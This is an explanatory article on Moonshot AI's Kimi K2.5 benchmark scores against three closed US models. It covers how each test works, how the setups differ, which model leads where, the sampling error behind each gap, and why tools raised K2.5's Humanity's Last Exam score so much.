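# Kimi K2.5's benchmark results against GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro

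## What is Kimi K2.5, and what do the five tests measure?

Kimi K2.5 is a large language model from Moonshot AI, a Beijing company that also runs the Kimi chatbot. Moonshot released the model on 27 January 2026, along with its scores on dozens of benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with known answers, which lets developers compare models. In the published scores, K2.5 is ahead of the leading US models on two well-known benchmarks and close to them on three others. K2.5 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its trained parameters (the numbers that determine how the model responds) and run it on their own hardware. The US models are closed, so users can reach them only through their makers' services.

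K2.5 needs a lot of hardware. According to Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the model has 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for any one token. (Tokens are the pieces of text, usually short words or parts of words, that a model reads and writes.) Only some parameters are active because K2.5 uses a design called a mixture of experts, in which a routing step picks 8 of 384 parallel sub-networks, the "experts", to process each token. A computer running K2.5 therefore does roughly the arithmetic of a 32-billion-parameter model but has to store all 1.04 trillion parameters.

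Moonshot built Kimi K2.5 by further training Kimi K2, its earlier text model, on about 15 trillion tokens of mixed text and visual data, so K2.5 accepts images and video as well as text. It can answer immediately, in instant mode, or reason in text first, sometimes at great length, in thinking mode. The closed models have similar controls, and some let the user choose a reasoning effort, which determines how long the model reasons.

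Moonshot mainly compared K2.5 with three closed models released in November and December 2025. Google launched the Gemini 3 family, which includes Gemini 3 Pro, in November, as Swagath (2025) noted in *OpenAI unveils GPT-5.2 improvements*. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 the same month. OpenAI announced GPT-5.2 in *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) on 11 December, less than seven weeks before K2.5 came out. Model announcements often claim the "state of the art", the best score known at a given date. A "global" state of the art counts all models, while an "open-source" one counts only open-weight models and is much easier to achieve.

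### Tools, context and test setups

A language model on its own only produces text. To give it tools, testers run it inside software that recognises requests in a set format. For instance, the model writes a search query, and the software runs the search and returns the results as text. "With tools" in a table of scores means that the model could search the web, open pages and run code before it answered. In an agentic task, the model takes many such steps, choosing each action after reading the result of the last one.

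A model's context window is the most text, counted in tokens, that it can take in at once. Moonshot tested K2.5 with a window of 256,000 tokens, very roughly 190,000 English words. A hard search question can exceed that limit because every web page the model opens takes up space. Testers can then count the question as failed or apply context management, a set of rules for dropping or shortening earlier text so that the model can continue. The crudest rule is discard-all, which deletes the whole history once it passes a set length and lets the model continue from the question.

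K2.5 also has a mode, Agent Swarm, that spreads the text over several context windows. A coordinating model divides the task and creates helper copies, which work in parallel and send back only what they found. According to Kimi's launch post, it can create up to 100 helpers.

A model's test setup is the software, instructions, tools and limits it is tested with (engineers often call this a "harness" or "scaffold"). The setup can affect a score more than the choice of model does. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that GPT-4's score on one set of programming tasks ranged from 2.7% to 28.3%, depending on the scaffold. A score therefore reflects both the model and the setup, and two companies' figures for the same test are comparable only as far as their setups are. The setup also includes reasoning effort. For its comparisons, Moonshot used Claude Opus 4.5 with extended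 thinking, GPT-5.2 at its "xhigh" effort and Gemini 3 Pro at its high thinking level.

### Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, and the data company Scale AI released Humanity's Last Exam in January 2025, when the best models already scored above 90% on popular academic tests. It has 2,500 questions in more than a hundred subjects, with an emphasis on mathematics. The paper *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports that nearly 1,000 experts contributed, most of them professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees.

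The questions are narrow and very hard. One asks how many paired tendons are supported by a small oval bone embedded in the tail muscles of hummingbirds. Another gives a verse from the Psalms in Hebrew and asks for every closed syllable, based on recent scholarship on the medieval Tiberian pronunciation. About 14% of the questions require the model to interpret an image. Models that cannot read images take only the rest, so scores on the full exam and the text-only part are not directly comparable.

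Twenty-four percent of the questions are multiple choice, with five or more options, and the rest call for a short exact answer. A second language model grades each response against the reference answer and accepts equivalent forms, such as a fraction in place of a decimal. Phan and colleagues used OpenAI's o3-mini as the grader.

Contributors had to try each question on several leading models, and only questions the models failed went on to expert review. More than 70,000 attempts yielded about 13,000 such questions, and two rounds of review cut these down to the final set. The very low scores at launch (2.7% for GPT-4o) were therefore partly a result of how the questions were selected. A question could qualify because it was deep or because it happened to trip up the models of 2024.

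According to Phan and colleagues, a high score would demonstrate expert-level performance on closed-ended questions with checkable answers, but would not by itself suggest that a model could do research on its own. The organisers wanted questions that a simple web lookup could not answer. A model with tools, however, can run dozens of searches and write its own programs, so its score also reflects how well it looks things up and calculates.

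Because the questions are public, a model may have seen them or their answers in training, or may find them online during the test, a problem called contamination. The organisers keep further questions private to check for models that do suspiciously well on the public ones.

### BrowseComp

BrowseComp depends on the web, which Humanity's Last Exam is designed to exclude. OpenAI released BrowseComp in spring 2025 to measure how well a model can find facts that are hard to find online. It has 1,266 problems, according to InfoQ's *OpenAI Launches BrowseComp to Benchmark AI Agents' Web Search and Deep Research* (2025), and a single one may require going through tens or even hundreds of websites.

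*Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (Allabadi, Bradbury and Malof, 2025) explains that the question writers worked backwards from the answer. They first picked a person, place or thing, then chose a set of properties that together identify it, and asked for the thing that has them all. One question is about a short-lived 1990s television series whose cast included an actor born in Tennessee, another who had immigrated from the Caribbean, and a third whose father had worked in law enforcement for over thirty years. These facts are easy to find if you know the series, but finding the series from the facts means searching through many actors and programmes, since none of the clues is much use alone.

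The writers also checked that another person could not answer within ten minutes, and that ChatGPT and an early version of OpenAI's Deep Research, a web-research agent, both failed. In 2025, Allabadi and colleagues tried 60 of the questions on three research agents, including one from Anthropic and one from Google, and none of them got any right.

BrowseComp answers are short, so grading means checking a name or a date against the reference answer. A judge model can do this. *BrowseMaster* (2025), a paper on a web-browsing agent, used a small one named xVerify-9B. The paper tested only 200 randomly chosen questions because of usage limits on a search service, so BrowseComp scores from different groups may be based on different numbers of questions.

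A model that does well on BrowseComp can search persistently, combine clues and drop a bad lead. But research requests tend to be vaguer and to have no single right answer, and the person asking usually wants sources weighed against each other. The backward method also has a weakness. A question writer cannot check every television series ever made, so they must rely partly on judgement to decide that exactly one answer fits the clues.

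Chen, Ma and colleagues argue in *BrowseComp-Plus* that BrowseComp scores are also hard to reproduce and to compare fairly, because the test relies on commercial search services whose workings are hidden and whose results change over time. Two models tested in different months, or with different search engines, do not have the same search results to work from.

### MMMU-Pro

The next two tests measure visual understanding. MMMU-Pro, from September 2024, consists of college-level questions about images such as charts, maps, medical scans and chemical structures. Yue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) built it to fix an older test, MMMU, which had 11,500 questions from college exams, quizzes and textbooks. In *MMMU-Pro*, they report that language models could answer some of those questions without seeing the image. One question showed a political cartoon and asked which group had most strongly supported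 the Grange, the organisation represented by a figure in the cartoon. A text-only model identified the Grange as a nineteenth-century American farmers' movement and correctly chose "Western farmers" from the four options.

Yue and colleagues repaired the test in three steps. First, they gave the questions, without images, to four text-only models, ten times each. They removed any question that at least three of the models answered correctly more than five times, then drew 1,800 of the remaining questions, 60 in each of 30 subjects. Second, they raised the number of options from four to as many as ten, which makes a guess less likely to be right. In the process they dropped another 70 questions that were only weakly linked to their images, leaving 1,730. Third, human annotators made a second version of every question as a screenshot or photograph, with the question text inside the picture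 and varied fonts and backgrounds. In this version, the model receives no separate text.

The test therefore has 3,460 items but only 1,730 distinct questions. The overall score is the average of the scores on the two versions. All the items are multiple choice, so grading only requires checking which option the model picked, and random guessing scores about 12% to 13%.

A high score is good evidence that a model can read a technical image and combine it with college-level knowledge of the subject. It is weaker evidence that the model does this as well as people, because Yue and colleagues estimated the human expert range of 73.0% to 85.4% from people's results on the older MMMU and had no one take the new test. The filter removed questions that four open models from 2024 could answer without the image, but a text-only model with much more knowledge might still answer some of the remaining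 questions that way.

### VideoMMMU

VideoMMMU, which its makers write as Video-MMMU, extends the idea to lectures. Researchers at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore and Carnegie Mellon University released it in January 2025. It has 300 educational videos in 30 college subjects, averaging about eight and a half minutes each. There are three questions per video, 900 in all.

*Video-MMMU* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) matches the three questions to three stages of learning. A perception question tests whether the model took in what was on the screen or what the speaker said, such as the values in a handwritten economics problem. A comprehension question tests whether it understood the lecture. The model may have to pick out every true statement from a list, or redo the lecturer's worked example with a new number, such as a launch angle of 30 degrees instead of 25. An adaptation question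 tests whether the model can apply the lecture to a new case. After a lecture on diseases of the pelvis, for example, it has to identify what is wrong in a new patient's X-ray.

A program, not a judge model, grades the responses. It extracts the option letter or number from each one, compares it with the key, and marks the response wrong if it finds no valid answer. The headline score is the percentage of all 900 questions answered correctly. Senior undergraduates scored 74.4% overall and 60.3% on the adaptation questions. They had watched the videos and could use course notes but not the internet.

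A model that already knew the subject can answer many of the questions without learning anything from the lecture, so that headline score does not measure learning, which is what the test is about. Hu and colleagues therefore also defined knowledge gain, which compares results on the adaptation questions before and after viewing. The student volunteers gained 33.1% and GPT-4o gained 15.6%. Moonshot's 86.6% for K2.5 is a headline score, which is usually all that companies quote.

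Most models taking VideoMMMU receive still frames from each video, and whoever runs the test chooses how many, which matters when comparing scores. Hu and colleagues gave 20 frames to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50 to GPT-4o. They also took the adaptation questions for science, engineering, medicine and business from MMMU and MMMU-Pro, so strong results on both VideoMMMU and MMMU-Pro are not fully independent evidence.

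### SWE-bench Verified

The last of the five tests measures how well a model repairs software. It is based on *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which researchers at Princeton and the University of Chicago released in October 2023. They collected about 90,000 past code changes from 12 popular open-source Python projects and kept those that had resolved a reported issue and had come with tests to check the fix. The final set had 2,294 tasks.

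In each task, the model gets the text of an issue, usually a bug report or feature request, along with the whole codebase as it stood before the fix, and must then edit the code. In one issue, a function named kernS in the algebra library SymPy crashed on the expression (2*x)/(x-1). The codebases average 438,000 lines, while the original programmers' fixes changed about 33 lines on average.

Grading uses tests that the model never sees. Some fail on the original code and should pass once the fault is fixed. Others already pass and should still pass after the edit, to check that it broke nothing else. The model gets credit only if every test passes. Nobody reviews the code, so how well the fix is written doesn't affect the score.

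The hidden tests were also the weak point of the original collection. In one task, the issue was about a function that ignored one of its settings, but the test required a warning message with exact wording that wasn't in the issue. To find such tasks, OpenAI hired 93 Python developers to review 1,699 of them, with three developers rating each one. A task was removed if any of the three raised a serious objection, which eliminated 68.3% of those reviewed. OpenAI and the makers of SWE-bench published 500 of the remaining tasks in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified.

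Most of these are small jobs. The developers estimated that 196 of the 500 would take an experienced engineer less than fifteen minutes, and only 45 more than an hour. A model with a high score is good at finding and fixing well-described faults in well-known Python projects, but may not be good at designing a new system or working in an unfamiliar codebase. By February 2026, OpenAI no longer trusted the benchmark even for its original purpose and had stopped reporting scores on it, citing faulty tests and contamination in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

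Setups on SWE-bench's main leaderboard range from a simple loop around one model to systems that make several attempts and review them. The maintainers added a separate "Bash Only" comparison for people who want to evaluate the models themselves.

This test also has the fewest tasks of the five, at 500, so its sampling error is the largest. Sampling error is the uncertainty in a score that comes from a test having a limited number of questions. If a model's true success rate is *p* and a test has *n* independent questions, the standard error of its score is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), and the score will fall within two standard errors of *p* about 95% of the time. For a success rate of 75%, that margin is nearly 4 percentage points either way on 500 tasks and less than 2 points on the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam. It is about 2.4 points on BrowseComp, about 2 on MMMU-Pro (counting its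 1,730 distinct questions), and nearly 3 on VideoMMMU, or somewhat more because its questions come in threes about the same video. Averaging several runs, as Moonshot did for its coding and vision scores, reduces the error from luck in a single attempt but not the error from the choice of questions.

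## What did Moonshot publish, and which model led on each test?

Moonshot claimed that Kimi K2.5 beat every other model on two of the five tests. On the other three, it claimed only to have beaten other open-weight models. Its short announcement, which the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced in a post titled *Kimi K2.5*, listed 50.2% on Humanity's Last Exam and 74.9% on BrowseComp under "Global SOTA on Agentic Benchmarks" (SOTA means state of the art). It listed the scores on MMMU-Pro, VideoMMMU and SWE-bench Verified under "Open-source SOTA on Vision and Coding".

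Moonshot also published scores for the rival models, so readers can easily check the claims against Moonshot's own figures. The scores below are percentages from the technical report, *Kimi K2.5*. An asterisk marks a rival's score that Moonshot measured itself.

| Test | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | K2.5 against the best closed model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
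| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 50.2 | 45.5 | 43.2 | 45.8 | +4.4 |
| BrowseComp | 74.9 | 65.8 | 57.8 | 59.2 | +9.1 |
| MMMU-Pro | 78.5 | 79.5* | 74.0 | 81.0 | −2.5 |
| VideoMMMU | 86.6 | 85.9 | 84.4* | 87.6 | −1.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 76.8 | 80.0 | 80.9 | 76.2 | −4.1 |

K2.5 led on Humanity's Last Exam and BrowseComp, Gemini 3 Pro on both vision tests, and Claude Opus 4.5 on the coding test. K2.5 did not come last on any of the five tests. In the BrowseComp row, K2.5, Claude and Gemini used context management. Without it, K2.5 scored 60.6%, behind GPT-5.2.

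The "global" claim also depends on which version of GPT-5.2 K2.5 is compared with. OpenAI sells a slower version, GPT-5.2 Pro, at twelve times the price per token. In its launch post, OpenAI reported a score of 50.0% for GPT-5.2 Pro on Humanity's Last Exam with search and Python. K2.5's 50.2% is higher by only the equivalent of five questions out of 2,500. Moonshot left GPT-5.2 Pro out of its main table and included it only in a smaller table about Agent Swarm. GPT-5.2 Pro's BrowseComp score there is 77.9%, above the 74.9% that Moonshot announced as the global state of the art.

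Moonshot's results support its "open-source" claim, but they include only two other open-weight models, DeepSeek-V3.2 for text and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B-Thinking for images and video. One or the other has a score in 47 rows of the main table, and K2.5 is ahead in all 47. (DeepSeek-V3.2 was tested only on the text questions of Humanity's Last Exam, and K2.5 also beat it on those, by 51.8% to 40.8% with tools.) On the three tests in the "open-source" claim, K2.5 led by 9.2 points on MMMU-Pro, 6.6 on VideoMMMU and 3.7 on SWE-bench Verified. Two models are too few to confirm that K2.5 beat all other open-weight models, or that it was "the most powerful open-source model to date", as Moonshot put it in the launch post, *Kimi K2.5*.

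### The count across all the tests

The main table in the technical report has 51 rows, each for one benchmark or one way of running it. Two rows are for Agent Swarm and have no scores for rival models. The table below shows which model scored highest in each of the other 49.

| Category | Rows | Kimi K2.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Tied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
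| Reasoning and general | 10 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Coding | 9 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Web search and office work | 7 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Images | 15 | 6 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Video | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Computer use | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| All | 49 | 14 | 16 | 10 | 8 | 1 |

Gemini 3 Pro led on the most tests, with 16. K2.5, which anyone can download, led on 14, more than GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.5.

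K2.5's 14 leads are concentrated in a few areas, though. Five are on text, and in all five the model could search the web. These are Humanity's Last Exam with tools, BrowseComp with context management, DeepSearchQA, FinSearchComp (searches for financial information) and Seal-0. In the nine general rows without tools, K2.5 came second among the four models twice, third five times and last twice. It did worst on SimpleQA Verified, which tests how many facts a model can recall without looking them up. K2.5 scored 36.9% and Gemini 3 Pro 72.1%. K2.5 can apparently make up for weaker recall when it can search.

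K2.5 leads in none of the nine coding rows, and in four of them it scored below every closed model with a result. Its other nine leads are on image and video tests, including three that test reading text or documents in images.

Counting leads gives a tiny margin the same weight as a large one. Four of K2.5's 14 leads are by 0.3 points or less: three on image tests (MathVista, BLINK and OmniDocBench 1.5) and one on a video test (MotionBench). If those four had gone the other way, K2.5 would have ten leads, the same as GPT-5.2 has now. Some of the rivals' leads are also small. GPT-5.2 is ahead of K2.5 by only 0.4 points on MMVU, a video test.

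The count also depends on which tests a company puts in its table. DeepLearning.AI, an education company, reported in *Kimi K2.5 Creates Its Own Workforce* that K2.5 had the highest score on 9 of 17 image and video benchmarks. Nvidia hosts a model card, *Kimi K2.5*, with an earlier version of Moonshot's table that has 17 such rows. K2.5 leads eight of them outright and ties with GPT-5.2 on a ninth. The technical report has four more image tests, and K2.5 leads only one of those, so its share of outright leads on images and video falls from 8 of 17 to 9 of 21.

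In several places in the report, Moonshot describes the results more favourably than the table supports. On ZeroBench, a very hard set of questions about images, K2.5 scored 9% without tools and 11% with them. Moonshot calls this "substantially ahead of competing models", but GPT-5.2 also scored 9% without tools, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 12% with them.

Moonshot cites K2.5's scores on two mathematics tests, HMMT 2025 and IMO-AnswerBench, as evidence of "superior reasoning depth", but GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro scored higher on both. In the passage on web search, Moonshot compares K2.5's 74.9% on BrowseComp with context management to Claude's 37.0% and Gemini's 37.8% without it. The table lists Claude at 57.8% and Gemini at 59.2% with context management, so the passage roughly doubles the gap.

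The report's abstract also doesn't distinguish between the two claims. It lists coding first among the domains with "state-of-the-art results", although the table has no coding test on which K2.5 beat all the closed models. Readers are better off relying on the table.

### Whose numbers are these?

Moonshot ran K2.5 itself on nearly every test. For one test of office work, it took all the scores, including K2.5's, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. For rival models, it used publicly available scores where it knew of them. Otherwise, it ran the tests itself, under what it describes as identical conditions, and marked the results with an asterisk. Of the closed models' 135 scores in the main table, 70 have an asterisk, including 43 of the 61 on image and video tests and 27 of the 74 on other tests.

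A score copied from a rival's own results probably shows its model near its best, because a company testing its own model can choose the tools, instructions and settings that suit it. But the copied score may come from a very different test setup. Re-running the test on the rival's model removes much of that difference, but the testers know less about the model and have less reason to fix a setup that doesn't suit it.

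Some of the re-run scores look odd. Moonshot measured Gemini 3 Pro at 57.2% on InfoVQA, which asks questions about infographics, while Alibaba's open-weight model scored 89.5%. Gemini also scored 90.3% on OCRBench, a test of reading text in images, so it could probably read the infographics. A fault in the run or in the answer formatting seems more likely to me than a real weakness of that size, but the published figures aren't enough to tell.

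In 10 of the 14 rows where K2.5 leads, Moonshot ran the test itself to get the strongest closed rival's score, so most of the leads depend on Moonshot's own testing of its competitors. The two "global" claims, on Humanity's Last Exam and BrowseComp, don't depend on it, because Moonshot copied the scores for the closest closed models.

Most of the rivals' scores on the five headline tests match what their makers published. OpenAI's launch post includes all five of GPT-5.2's scores. Google DeepMind's page for Gemini 3 Pro includes four of that model's scores but has none for BrowseComp. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, a document about the model's abilities and risks, includes its 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified.

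Moonshot doesn't give a source for Claude's 57.8% or Gemini's 59.2% on BrowseComp. The same Anthropic system card reports results on BrowseComp-Plus, which uses a fixed collection of documents, rather than on BrowseComp itself.

Two of Moonshot's published MMMU-Pro scores have unclear origins. Moonshot put an asterisk on GPT-5.2's 79.5% to mark it as its own measurement, but OpenAI had already published the same figure. Either the two companies got the same result or the asterisk is a mistake. Claude's 74.0% has no asterisk, but Anthropic's system card for the later Claude Opus 4.6 lists Opus 4.5 at 70.6% without tools and 73.9% with them, so the 74.0% may be a score with tools. Neither uncertainty changes the order of the four models, since Claude is last either way.

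Because Moonshot copied scores, its description of the settings doesn't fit all of them. Moonshot lists Claude Opus 4.5 as running with extended thinking, but Anthropic got the 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified with extended thinking off, and 80.6% with it on. Anthropic also turned reasoning off for Humanity's Last Exam with tools. The setting changed the coding score by only 0.3 points, but the difference could be larger on the exam, where Anthropic did not publish a result that combined tools with reasoning.

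GPT-5.2 has no score in 8 of the table's 49 rows, and K2.5 leads three of those. Gemini 3 Pro has no score in three rows, and Claude has a score in every row. Moonshot skipped some of the more expensive tests for GPT-5.2 because it couldn't get stable access to the model through OpenAI's service. On the image tests it did run, Moonshot counted GPT-5.2's failures to respond as wrong answers.

Moonshot's general settings for K2.5 were a context window of 256,000 tokens, a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95. To pick each token, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token and then draws one at random. A temperature of 1.0 leaves the probabilities unchanged, while a lower one makes the most likely tokens even more likely. A top-p of 0.95 limits the draw to the most likely tokens that together make up 95% of the probability. With these settings, K2.5 can answer the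 same question correctly in one run and wrongly in the next.

Averaging several runs evens out that luck. Moonshot averaged three runs for images and video and five for coding. It ran most of its agentic tests only once, including BrowseComp and Humanity's Last Exam with tools, which Moonshot classes as agentic. The two "global" scores are therefore single-run results.

Moonshot revised some details after the launch. The launch post lists 32 runs behind Moonshot's scores on two mathematics competitions, and the technical report lists 64. GPT-5.2's score on Video-MME, a video test, is 82.1% on the model card and 86.0% in the report. The headline scores in the table above are the same in both.

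### How much of each lead could be chance?

Even with identical setups, sampling error could account for part of each gap. On Humanity's Last Exam, K2.5's score has a standard error, √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), of √(0.502 × 0.498 / 2,500), or 1.0 percentage point, and Gemini 3 Pro's is about the same.

The gap between two scores is less certain than either score, since both can be off. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the gap is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors. For the exam, that is √(1.0² + 1.0²), or about 1.4 points. K2.5's lead of 4.4 points is therefore about 3.1 standard errors. The same calculation for all five tests, comparing K2.5 with the best closed model in Moonshot's main table, gives:

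| Test | Questions | Best closed model | K2.5's standard error | K2.5's lead or deficit | Standard error of the gap | Gap in standard errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 2,500 | Gemini 3 Pro | 1.0 | +4.4 | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| BrowseComp | 1,266 | GPT-5.2 | 1.2 | +9.1 | 1.8 | 5.0 |
| MMMU-Pro | 1,730 | Gemini 3 Pro | 1.0 | −2.5 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| VideoMMMU | 900 | Gemini 3 Pro | 1.1 | −1.0 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
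| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.9 | −4.1 | 2.6 | 1.6 |

Statisticians usually treat a gap of less than about two standard errors as too small to rule out chance. K2.5's lead on Humanity's Last Exam is 3.1 standard errors. Two equally good models would differ by at least that much only about once in 500 comparisons, so the lead is very unlikely to be luck, and K2.5's lead on BrowseComp is even less likely to be. Equally good models would show a gap at least as large as Claude's on SWE-bench Verified about one time in nine, and one at least as large as Gemini's on VideoMMMU more than half the time.

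Both of K2.5's leads are statistically clear, and on this calculation none of its three deficits is. The calculation only accounts for chance, so it doesn't show whether K2.5 led on BrowseComp because it was the better model or because it had a more helpful setup.

K2.5's lead on Humanity's Last Exam also depends on which model it is compared with. Its lead over GPT-5.2 Pro is 0.2 points, or about 0.14 standard errors, which is effectively a tie. The claim that K2.5 leads open-source models in coding is also less secure than it looks, because its 3.7-point lead over DeepSeek-V3.2 on SWE-bench Verified is only about 1.4 standard errors.

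The figures for the two vision tests are approximate. If the two versions of each MMMU-Pro question counted separately, Gemini's lead would be 2.6 standard errors instead of 1.8, and the right value is between the two. On VideoMMMU, each video has three questions, which makes Gemini's one-point lead even weaker evidence.

Comparing the models question by question is more exact. Both models answered the same questions, many of which are easy or hard for both, but the calculation above treats the models as if they had taken separate tests. Only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong help show which is better. If *b* is the share that only the first model got right and *c* the share that only the second did, the gap is *b* − *c* and its standard error is √((*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²)/*n*).

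On SWE-bench Verified, treating the results as independent implies that Claude and K2.5 had different outcomes on about 33% of the tasks. If they differed on only 15%, with Claude alone succeeding on 9.55% and K2.5 alone on 5.45%, the gap would still be 4.1 points, but its standard error would fall from 2.6 to 1.7 points, and Claude's lead would be 2.4 standard errors. The lead would exceed two standard errors if the models differed on fewer than about 21% of tasks. Claude's advantage in coding may therefore be real, but checking would require both models' results on each task, and the published tables contain only totals.

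Averaging repeated runs, which leaves the error from the choice of questions in place, helps much less than one might expect. Suppose K2.5 always solves 66.8% of the 500 tasks, never solves 13.2%, and has an even chance on the remaining 20%. Its average score is then 76.8%, as reported. The standard error is 1.9 points for one run and 1.7 for the average of five, and no number of runs would bring it below 1.6. (This error matters when the score is meant to show how well a model repairs software in general. For the narrower question of which model did better on these particular 500 tasks, only the luck in the runs counts.)

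Published error margins can understate the uncertainty in a score. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 59.27% plus or minus 1.34% over 1,335 trials on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests work in a computer's command line. The standard formula gives that margin if every trial counts as a new question, but the test has only 89 tasks, each attempted 15 times. With *n* set to 89, the standard error could be as high as 5.2 points. Claude's 8.5-point lead over K2.5 on that test is more than six times the published margin, but may be only about 1.6 times the standard error.

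## Why did K2.5 lead on Humanity's Last Exam only when it had tools?

Without tools, K2.5 scored 30.1% on Humanity's Last Exam, the lowest of the four models but just behind Claude Opus 4.5's 30.8%. With tools, it scored 50.2%, the highest of the four. Every model did better with tools, but K2.5 improved far more than the others. The scores below are percentages from Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K2.5*, except GPT-5.2 Pro's, which OpenAI published.

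| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30.1 | 50.2 | +20.1 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 36.6 | 50.0 | +13.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.8 | 43.2 | +12.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 34.5 | 45.5 | +11.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.5 | 45.8 | +8.3 |

A gain of 20.1 points is about 500 of the exam's 2,500 questions. Gemini 3 Pro gained about 200.

In Moonshot's breakdown by question type, tools raised K2.5's score from 31.5% to 51.8% on text questions and from 21.3% to 39.8% on questions with images. The gain was almost as large with images (18.5 points) as with text (20.3 points), even though a picture is harder to look up than a phrase. K2.5 can also run code on a picture, and the technical report includes examples of it solving a maze and measuring the slices of a pie chart this way.

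### Why did tools help K2.5 so much?

K2.5 probably gained more from tools partly because it recalls far fewer facts than Gemini, so it had more to look up. Searching helps less when a model already knows the fact, which would explain why Gemini gained the least. But weak recall can't be the whole explanation. On SimpleQA Verified, which tests factual recall, GPT-5.2 (38.9%) and Claude (44.1%) scored much closer to K2.5 than to Gemini, yet they gained much less from tools on Humanity's Last Exam than K2.5 did.

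OpenAI's models show how tools can make up for a weaker model. GPT-5.1, the version before GPT-5.2, scored 25.7% without tools and 42.7% with them, a gain of 17.0 points. GPT-5.2 beat it by 8.8 points without tools but by only 2.8 points with them, apparently because the newer model could answer many questions unaided that the older one needed tools for. DeepSeek-V3.2, which also had a low score without tools, gained 15.7 points on the text questions. K2.5's gain looks less unusual next to those two gains than next to Gemini's. Claude doesn't fit this pattern, because it scored slightly higher than K2.5 without tools but 7 points lower with them.

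K2.5's training may account for some of the difference. K2 Thinking, the reasoning model Moonshot released in November 2025, scored 23.9% on the text questions without tools and 44.9% with them. That 21.0-point gain is slightly larger than K2.5's on the same questions, so Moonshot's models were already gaining this much from tools before K2.5. K2.5 beat K2 Thinking by 7.6 points without tools and 6.9 points with them, which suggests that most of its progress was in what it could answer unaided.

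Moonshot fine-tuned K2.5 on example responses that were partly meant to teach precise use of tools. It then used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. On tasks with checkable answers, including agentic ones, the reward depended mainly on whether K2.5 got the right result. K2.5 had therefore practised searching, calculating and settling on an answer, which is much of what the exam with tools requires. The US companies also train their models to use tools, but they publish much less about how, so outsiders can't tell whether K2.5 practised more.

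### How did Moonshot run the exam with tools?

The setup may also have contributed to the gain. Moonshot gave K2.5 a search engine, a web browser and a Python environment. In the system prompt, the instructions that come before the question, Moonshot described the problem as very difficult and told K2.5, "You must use tools to help your reasoning". It also told K2.5 to check uncertain information by searching, prefer trustworthy sources such as academic databases, do calculations in code, and recall what the question was asking before answering.

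These instructions matter because a model with a search tool sometimes answers from memory instead, and may be wrong. Someone who gives K2.5 the same tools without the same instructions may see a smaller gain than Moonshot did.

Moonshot limited K2.5's output on the exam to 96,000 tokens. Without tools, K2.5 wrote about 24,000 tokens per text question on average, so the limit probably cut off few of its answers. Gemini 3 Pro scored higher while writing about 13,000. Moonshot doesn't specify whether the limit applies to each step or to the whole attempt when K2.5 uses tools.

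The setup manages context with a method called Hide-Tool-Result. In each round, K2.5 reasons, calls one or more tools and gets back the results. Once the context passes a certain length, which Moonshot hasn't published, the software deletes all tool results except those from the latest round but keeps all of K2.5's reasoning.

For example, suppose each round adds 10,000 tokens of web pages and 1,000 tokens of reasoning. If the software keeps everything, K2.5 will fill its 256,000-token window after 23 rounds. If the software deletes the old pages, each earlier round takes up only 1,000 tokens, leaving room for more than 200 rounds (or 96, if the output limit applies to the whole attempt).

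With Hide-Tool-Result, K2.5 keeps its conclusions about a page but loses the page itself. If it later needs a detail it didn't write down, it has to open the page again. Discard-all, which Moonshot used on BrowseComp, is much harsher because it deletes the reasoning too. Moonshot didn't publish a score for the exam with tools but without Hide-Tool-Result, so we can't tell how much the rule affected the score.

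Moonshot also doesn't name the model that graded K2.5's answers. Scale AI notes that different judges or grading instructions can give slightly different results in borderline cases, such as when it's unclear how precise a number has to be. Such differences are unlikely to matter much for a 4.4-point lead but could easily matter for a 0.2-point lead.

### Did the rivals have the same conditions?

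Moonshot copied the scores of all three closed models on this exam, so in the comparison with tools, each of the four models almost certainly ran in a different company's setup.

OpenAI tested GPT-5.2 with search and Python at the highest reasoning effort, in a research environment that it says may differ slightly from the product. Its announcement doesn't include the instructions it gave the model, a rule for handling long contexts or a list of blocked websites. The published details aren't enough to tell whether Moonshot's setup suited K2.5 better or worse than the other setups suited their models.

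K2.5 led GPT-5.2 Pro by 0.2 points with tools, but a small change in the tools, the instructions or the grading could reverse that lead. Without tools, GPT-5.2 Pro was 6.5 points ahead.

The scores of xAI's Grok 4 Heavy don't contradict Moonshot's claim to the global state of the art. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) cites Grok 4 Heavy's 50.7% as the best score with web search in August 2025, but that score covers only the text questions, on which K2.5 got 51.8%. On the full exam, Grok 4 Heavy scored 44.4%.

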